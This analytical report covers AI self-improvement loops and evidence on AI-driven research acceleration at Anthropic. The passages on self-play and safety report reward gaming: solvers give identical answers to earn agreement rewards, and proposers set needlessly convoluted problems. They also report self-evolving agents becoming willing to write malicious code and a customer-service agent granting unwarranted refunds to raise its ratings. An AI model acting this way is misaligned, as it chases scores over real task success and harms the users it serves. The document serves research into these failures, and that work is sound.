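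On school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues saw the gap fall almost to zero within two or three rounds of the cycle, at a similar rate in models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. One likely reason is that training removes the mistakes the checker can catch and leaves the ones it accepts. The answers also became less varied. With each round, the models became more likely to find at least one right answer in a few attempts, but they became less likely to find one in many attempts. They were more reliable on problems they could often solve, but lost correct answers they had produced only rarely.

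Some of the first round's improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. This is why the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by more than the gap.

Moving from easier problems to harder ones may keep the process going for longer. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model's answers to unlabelled problems became more accurate over a short run of three rounds, even as the problems got harder.

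### How rare cases disappear

A model can lose rare cases even if no checker rejects them. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when models train repeatedly on model-generated data, the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappear and the models drift towards a poor approximation of it. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises this result, known as model collapse.

Chance alone can make rare words disappear when models train on each other's output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 of the original text contains a certain dialect word, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of those sentences contains the word, in which case the next model can't learn it. If the word survives, there is a similar risk in the next generation. The chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 84 per cent,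 while a word that appears in half of all sentences is almost certain to survive. Real language models give unseen words a small probability, so they would lose rare words less abruptly.

The standard reply to concerns about collapse is that developers can keep the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that this works for linear regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum to data. The error grows without limit if each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the process almost surely avoids collapse if each model trains on all the data so far, including the original data.

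A simpler case shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average from 100 measurements, with a typical error of 1 unit, and then generates 100 new measurements around its estimate. If these replace the old ones, the errors pile up, and after 100 generations the estimate is typically 10 units off (√100). If all the measurements stay in the pool, the second generation's error counts for only a half, the third's for a third, and so on. The typical total error is then

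√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.3 units, although only 1 per cent of the pool is real by the hundredth generation. However, the pool is then 100 times its original size, so retraining on all of it takes much more compute.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a related problem, estimating a bell curve when the training process treats real and generated data alike, and derives a criterion for whether training collapses or stays stable. The amount of real data needed depends on the setting. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) mixed new real data into each round of training for a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. On a simulated dataset, the output kept drifting when 10 per cent of the data was new and real, but stayed stable at 90 per cent.

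*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls recovery from collapse "nearly impossible". That may be true of a model that keeps training on its own output, but anyone who still has the original data or an earlier checkpoint can start again. Collapse is therefore little risk to a laboratory that keeps its old data. To improve, however, a model needs new problems as well as old data.

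### Self-play

In self-play, the model invents problems as well as solving them. A proposer sets tasks that are difficult but possible for a solver, and both learn from the results. The two can be separate copies of a model or one model with two prompts. In principle this could continue indefinitely, because the tasks get harder as the solver improves.

Most of these systems have stopped improving early. R-Zero, from 2025, levelled off after a few rounds, according to *SPADE* (2026). The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) peaked within about 50 training steps, and rounds after the second added little or nothing. But in *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, average accuracy was still rising in the fifth and last round.

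One explanation for the plateaus, from *R-Diverse* (2026), is that problems can look new while exercising the same reasoning skills. *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geospatial reasoning, offers some support for the idea that models plateau because they run out of new material. It had nearly levelled off by its sixth round on a fixed set of questions, but kept improving when researchers doubled the accumulated questions at each version. Adding questions is therefore a way past the plateau, but the amount of data needed grows quickly if every further step requires twice as much.

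Self-play can also destroy abilities a model started with. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver, which predicted the outputs, earned rewards either for correct predictions or for agreement among its 16 attempts. They repeated the experiment in a much simpler programming language, in which every program has one unambiguous output.

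| Language and solver's reward | Accuracy at start | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, correct answers | 14% | 71% | 0.2 to 0.6% |
| Python, agreement | 14% | 67% | 0.2 to 0.7% |
| Simple language, correct answers | 53% | 61% | 50 to 58% |
| Simple language, agreement | 53% | 60 to 63% | 18 to 38% |

With the filter, even a solver that received no information about the right answers improved almost fivefold on Python. Without the filter, the training data filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was often no right answer to learn. A solver rewarded for agreement could also easily get full marks by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. This happened in the simple language too.

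The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises the finding as showing that models collapse whenever either the filter or the reward fails. But in the experiments, the filter mattered much more than the reward, since rewarding mere agreement did little harm while the filter was on.

When the filter let through 5 per cent of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 16 to 44 points. Scores on separate tests held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so small failures would be easy to miss. Even when the filter let no bad programs through, learning levelled off because the proposer ran out of new problems.

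In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used 200 rounds of self-play to train a 7-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. One copy of the model set problems for another to solve. They found that in long runs the proposer learns to set needlessly complicated problems, which count as difficult but teach the solver nothing useful. In one run, over 80 per cent of the problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". To prevent this, they added a third copy of the model as a guide, which scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem that the solver had not yet proved.

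With the guide, the solver took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually have stalled, as estimated from a fitted curve. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had up to 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on those same problems. With the guide, the solver's estimated ceiling was also only 7 per cent higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. People still did some of the improving, because the researchers had read the problems generated in a long test run and adjusted the guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

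### New facts and forgotten ones

Programs can check proofs and code, but a model also has to learn facts. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study notes. Their system, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications.
2. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the notes.
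3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the system trains the model to write notes like the ones that led to the best scores.

With SEAL, a model gets better at producing its own training data, though it relies on questions and answers that came with the passages it trains on. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training and only 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Adding the model's own notes raised this to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of SEAL raised it to 47.0 per cent. Training with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

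A better prompt raised the score as much as SEAL's training did. The original model scored 49.4 per cent when Zweiger and colleagues asked it to rewrite each passage in a few different ways. SEAL training then added another six points, nearly all in the first round. Across the five prompts they tried, the first round added 5.0 points on average and the second added 1.9. Both rounds tested the same number of self-edits, so each point gained in the second round took more than two and a half times as many tests as in the first.

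The gains also faded as updates accumulated. Zweiger and colleagues had the model update itself on eight passages in turn and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it never collapsed completely. SEAL's reward depends only on the current passage, so training did not penalise forgetting.

They suggest penalising any loss of accuracy on earlier tasks, or restricting updates to changes that interfere less with existing knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each proposed edit for forgetting and rejects or scales down the harmful ones. This protects old knowledge, but the model presumably learns less from some new passages.

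Training on everything at once may work better than training in sequence. When the model trained on notes for 200 passages in a single run, it answered 43.8 per cent of the questions about them, not far below its score after studying one passage at a time. Much of the forgetting may therefore come from learning in sequence. The remedy would then resemble the one for model collapse, which is to mix old data with new. It would also have the same drawback, because each round would require more training than the last.

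### Whether safety training survives

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but a self-improvement loop that scores only task performance doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models and agents before and after they learned from their own experience. Every model that trained on data it had generated had lower safety scores afterward.

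In Absolute Zero, a self-play system for coding, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started. Some of these models were base models, which have not had the usual safety training, so they had less safe behaviour to lose. But safety scores also fell for an agent built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had received that training.

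An agent can become more willing to write malicious code without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent, a coding agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of software tasks, during which it kept notes on successful strategies. Before it had these notes, it refused 99.4 per cent of 160 requests for malicious code. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. Deleting the notes would restore the old behaviour, but it would also bring back any coding mistakes they had helped to prevent.

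The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent was stable for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

*SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing agents before and after they evolve does not establish that self-evolution caused the failures. This is a fair criticism of the SE-Agent result, because any long stretch of coding advice in the prompt might make a model less likely to refuse. A control with the same amount of unrelated coding text would show whether the agent's own experience was the cause.

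*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) rules out the alternative explanation that the agents had learned from harmful examples. Its agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and researchers tested them every 20 steps. Attacks still became more successful early on, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

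### From small models to large ones

Most of the experiments that changed weights used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models have. Song and colleagues found that, with a suitable checking method, the share of a model's remaining errors that selection could remove rose with pretraining compute. Larger models should therefore gain more from each round. But their gains ran out about as quickly as those of smaller models, which suggests that scale makes the steps bigger without adding more of them. Forgetting may not scale in the same way, and SEAL's test of it used only one model, with 7 billion parameters.

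The effect of memory on safety is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in a model with 480 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented records in which bad behaviour, such as reassuring a patient who needed urgent treatment, was rewarded as a success. Every model sometimes repeated the behaviour, but only when given the records.

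Gains are most likely to last in mathematics and programming, where a checker outside the model can reject bad work throughout training. Factual knowledge and caution are more fragile, and a developer who wants to keep them has to keep testing for them or training on the data that taught them. This adds work to every round, which experiments that measure only the newest skill leave out.

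## Measurements inside AI companies

Small experiments can isolate one loop, but they can't show whether a leading developer is building better models faster than it used to. Answering that takes data from inside the companies, such as the test scores of unreleased models and records of staff, computing and AI use. Companies publish a few of these figures and keep most of the rest secret, partly because rivals could learn from them.

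In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to such records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with a clear definition of success.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

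The blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

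METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so it can track progress after individual tests have become too easy. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

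Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, its technical document about that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it adds data from newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that, from the public models alone, one could still have seen a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

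The published estimates vary a good deal:

| Estimated speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card |
| 1.9 | METR, including the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR, including other developers' models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR, using other methods of analysis |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) is the source for the last two rows. The bottom of the range matters most, because a figure of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

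The estimate of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic started from an unusually low rate. For example, its scores might have risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the industry as a whole had been gaining 13.6 points a year in the earlier period, 19 points would be only 1.4 times as fast, and part of Anthropic's acceleration would be catching up. Another explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, comparing Anthropic only with its own past would probably be more reliable.

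Investigators had not expected to find a doubling. According to thezvi, METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, not that it does 80 per cent of the research. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without the extra help from AI, the pace would be about 1.18, so that help makes progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

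The total effect of AI could be larger, because METR's baseline already includes any speed-up that Anthropic's staff were getting from AI before October 2025. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in a study Anthropic ran in August 2025, engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20 per cent of their tasks to Claude.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute in the earlier period, so training compute could explain a faster pace only if it had started growing faster. But the finding covers only training compute. A company can also spend more on experiments or on running AI agents, and spending on agents is part of how AI speeds up research.

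Causes other than AI probably mattered more at the beginning. METR thinks they played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. People can speed up AI progress by inventing a better method. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to models trained to reason at length.

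The timing fits a growing contribution from AI, but it can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes at Anthropic in the same year. A better test would give some research teams the newest model and others an older one, then compare their results. Anthropic might not want to run this test because it could slow down the teams using the older model.

METR also looked for anything likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. However, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the conclusion. The result does not show that no bottleneck exists, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic has already hit one. Models in which labour and computing are strong complements imply that a bottleneck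 would appear at some point.

### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right heavily. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that its findings depended on redacted evidence and describe some of it in general terms.

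Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though he found it hard to say by how much, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

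This concern is reasonable if the missing material includes research methods. A rival would probably learn little from an annual total for staff or research spending, although that total might still be commercially sensitive.

thezvi reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. That may be so, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore can't assume that the missing pages would raise the estimate. The figure of 80 per cent suffers most from the redactions, because anyone can at least argue about a trend in scores, whereas the division between AI and other causes rests largely on METR's judgement.

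### An acceleration of just under two

A small difference in the estimate matters to Anthropic because the company has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development, and to make its AI harder to steal, before it reaches that point.

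In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the research's speed. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had less confidence in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too well for the tests to register further improvement. METR has the same difficulty with public models. In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

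METR also reviewed a private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also described a true factor above two as plausible. Using figures from it, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

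METR has the stronger argument. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2 per cent, so a reader who learns only that the figure is below two will probably imagine it further below two than the private estimate was.

The August report and the November assessment also use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares progress with an earlier period. By METR's central figures, Anthropic has made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year, and AI caused most of the increase. Someone could accept all of those figures and still conclude that the extra help from AI has made research only 1.6 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

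Anthropic has incentives to report both faster and slower progress. Tom's Hardware notes that the company published its self-reported, unaudited figures in June, days after filing to go public, when investors might welcome signs of rapid progress. The company also has a reason to choose the lower figure when it states that it has not reached its own safety threshold. These incentives don't show that either set of figures is wrong, but they are a good reason to want outside access to the data.

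### Eight times the code

Most of the June figures come from *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

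The two figures also seem slightly inconsistent. If total output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer produced in 2024, even though people now type much less code. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its system fails to credit Claude with some lines, and that others are automatically generated. The remaining fifth therefore does not measure what people write by hand, and more automatically generated code could inflate the total without anybody doing more research.

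Eight times as much useful code would not mean eight times as much research. Suppose one unit of research takes an hour of coding and an hour of other work. If coding became instantaneous, researchers could finish a unit every hour instead of every two, doubling their output of both research and code. If each unit still needed the same amount of code and other work, neither could rise further. Since code rose eightfold, researchers must be using much more code for each hour of other work.

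Kwa (2026), in a note METR published as a personal opinion, argues that this still implies a large gain. If new code is as good and as concise as old code, then under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. In one common model, where coding and other work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output (√8). But if that code is worth only twice as much as before, the model gives 1.4 times the output (√2).

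Kwa says others at METR disagree. A reader of Kwa's note objected that a team that can produce code easily can test more product ideas but may find good ones only about as often as before. More code also needs more review, and Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. It also says its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it counts as four years of progress only if the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time.

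### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an automation index. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, who writes about economics and careers, extrapolated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year (quoted by thezvi).

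This kind of index measures who directs the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude took over tasks that used to fill 26 per cent of researchers' time and finished them instantly, while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI can also speed up research that people still lead. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration so far comes from this kind of assistance, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. So the speed-up could have started well before the index began to rise.

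A share also can't rise above 100 per cent, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over. Anthropic has some evidence of this from real research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher was about to make a poor choice, and had various Claude models suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude seems to be better at correcting researchers' mistakes than at improving on their good decisions.

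OpenAI has described its progress using job titles. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards one. The intern milestone describes what the system can do, so it is compatible with almost any speed-up in research.

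### Four times, then twelve

The largest estimates of speed-up come from employee surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In informal Slack polls that METR saw, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

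METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It had already criticised an earlier survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026), where it objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question had been and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic accepts that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

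The survey answers and METR's estimate contradict each other less than they seem to, because employees could be right about their own tasks and the company would still speed up by much less. If AI makes 60 per cent of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the researcher is 2.2 times as fast overall. Even a twelvefold increase in research labour would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast, using Davidson and Houlden's median value for the returns to parallel labour.

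Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they are becoming hard to run. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier METR trial in which AI tools from the first half of 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the developers who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate the average gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who had several agents working at once.

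Surveys probably exaggerate the effect, and the newer trial probably understates it. Averaging the two would not give a reliable estimate, because nobody knows how large either error is.

### Tasks that are easy to mark

METR's central estimate doesn't rely on what employees think, but it covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani describe these in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, rather than messier work that is hard to define. Training methods work best where a checker can reject bad answers, so scores on such tasks may well rise faster than general usefulness. METR also allows for the opposite error, because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

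One of Anthropic's own tests shows how misleading results on an easily scored task can be. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are comparable between models because they all start with the same code. But Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

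Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show a wide gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. AI at these companies can handle only much shorter research tasks than popular forecasts imply. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

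This is a serious objection to using benchmark trends to predict when AI will do years of research unaided, but a weaker one to METR's finding, because progress can fall short of an ambitious forecast and still be faster than it was a year ago. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. If Anthropic published success rates on its real research tasks, with the same mix of tasks each quarter, outsiders could see whether progress on messy work is speeding up too.

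Revenue offers another check, since customers pay for what AI does outside a test. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But the growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if each company's growth rate stays constant, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

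### The missing price

None of the published figures shows how much research effort each further gain takes. Suppose a company improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago. If its research effort has also doubled, each gain takes as much effort as before. If effort has risen tenfold, each gain takes five times as much, and the company is getting faster only because its effort has grown faster than the gains have become harder. The pace doubles in both cases, so the doubling alone doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

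OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months, but this covers only part of the cost of further progress. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so it could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent or from 0.5 to 50, which would leave very different amounts of computing for experiments. OpenAI would need to report the actual shares and how much more progress the extra coding produced.

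METR saw Anthropic's data on headcount, training compute and spending on agents. Anthropic could use this data to calculate how much research effort each unit of improvement took in successive models. It could publish the result as an index starting at 100, without revealing its budget or methods.

*When AI builds itself* comes closest to putting a price on progress in its account of one project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $186 per percentage point. If the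 two people worked 40 hours each, they took about 3.5 hours per point and the agents needed about 8, although the agents' later points may have been harder to gain. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

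## Whether the feedback loop now sustains itself

Companies keep private most of the data needed to tell whether the feedback loop sustains itself, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public data. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating on its own, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The estimate depends on a few uncertain numbers, and plausible changes to some of them reverse the conclusion.

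### What one index point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and follow a gain once around the loop:

1. One per cent more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1 per cent. This assumes that both have tripled every year, so returns to research are 1.
2. One per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 ECI points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. The figure comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms raise scores as much as an equal increase in compute.
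3. Each extra ECI point raises research effort by some percentage that nobody has measured.

The loop's strength is the product of the three steps, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The first two steps contribute 1 × 6.5, so the third must be at least

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

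To judge whether real gains are that large, Cunningham and colleagues went back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in a survey, the average gain per point is

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. To average 15 per cent a point, the same 16 points would have had to multiply research effort nearly twelvefold.

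### How far the inputs can move the answer

The gain from the latest points can be much larger than the average over all 16. Suppose the first ten points each made research 4 per cent more productive. For the overall gain to be fourfold, the last six must each have added 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

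Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes only people's work, which is one part of research. The survey asked about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are counted up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point is smaller.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.56 |
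| Last six points added 18 per cent each | 1.08 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles each year, not triples | 0.89 |
| AI makes people 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 0.14 to 0.28 |
| Human work carries a third of the weight in research effort | 0.19 |

The range of 1.4 to 2 comes from a 2026 METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The one-third weight comes from their citation of an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Both rows put the loop far below the threshold, but faster growth in efficiency would put it above. The calculation also leaves out the slower loop through revenue.

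Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to find the missing number: multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with having more copies. Research from 2023 implies that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. At the top of that range, the loop reaches the threshold if about half of all research spending goes on running AI. At the bottom, practically all of the spending would have to.

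No company publishes this share, but it is probably rising fast at OpenAI, given the 100-fold jump in the share of research compute going to internal AI coding. A larger share would strengthen the loop, but it would also mean that research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Returns to research would then be below 1 unless efficiency has also sped up.

A trial inside a company could replace most of this guesswork. With only a few research teams, a 15 per cent difference in research productivity between two neighbouring models would be hard to detect. For models six points apart, the threshold is a 2.5-fold difference, which would be much easier to detect.

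### A doubled pace below the threshold

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that speedup doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself. If growth has settled at a steady rate, Cunningham and colleagues' model can be used to calculate how much a loop of 0.56 would speed up progress, though they don't do this calculation themselves.

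Suppose extra people and chips produce one unit of progress. That unit improves the AI, which helps produce another 0.56 units. Those lead to 0.32 more, then 0.18, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + 0.56³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

AI would therefore improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the loop, even though the loop is well below the threshold for sustaining itself. The full effect would take several development cycles to appear. METR's central figures imply that extra help from AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. In a steady state, a loop strength of only about 0.4 would produce that speedup.

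A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop is below the threshold either, because a loop above it would also double the pace before speeding it up further. Above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs stopped growing. If the loop is below it, the pace depends on the supply of new people and chips, and would eventually halve if growth in that supply halved. Local opposition to data centres therefore matters more if the loop is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

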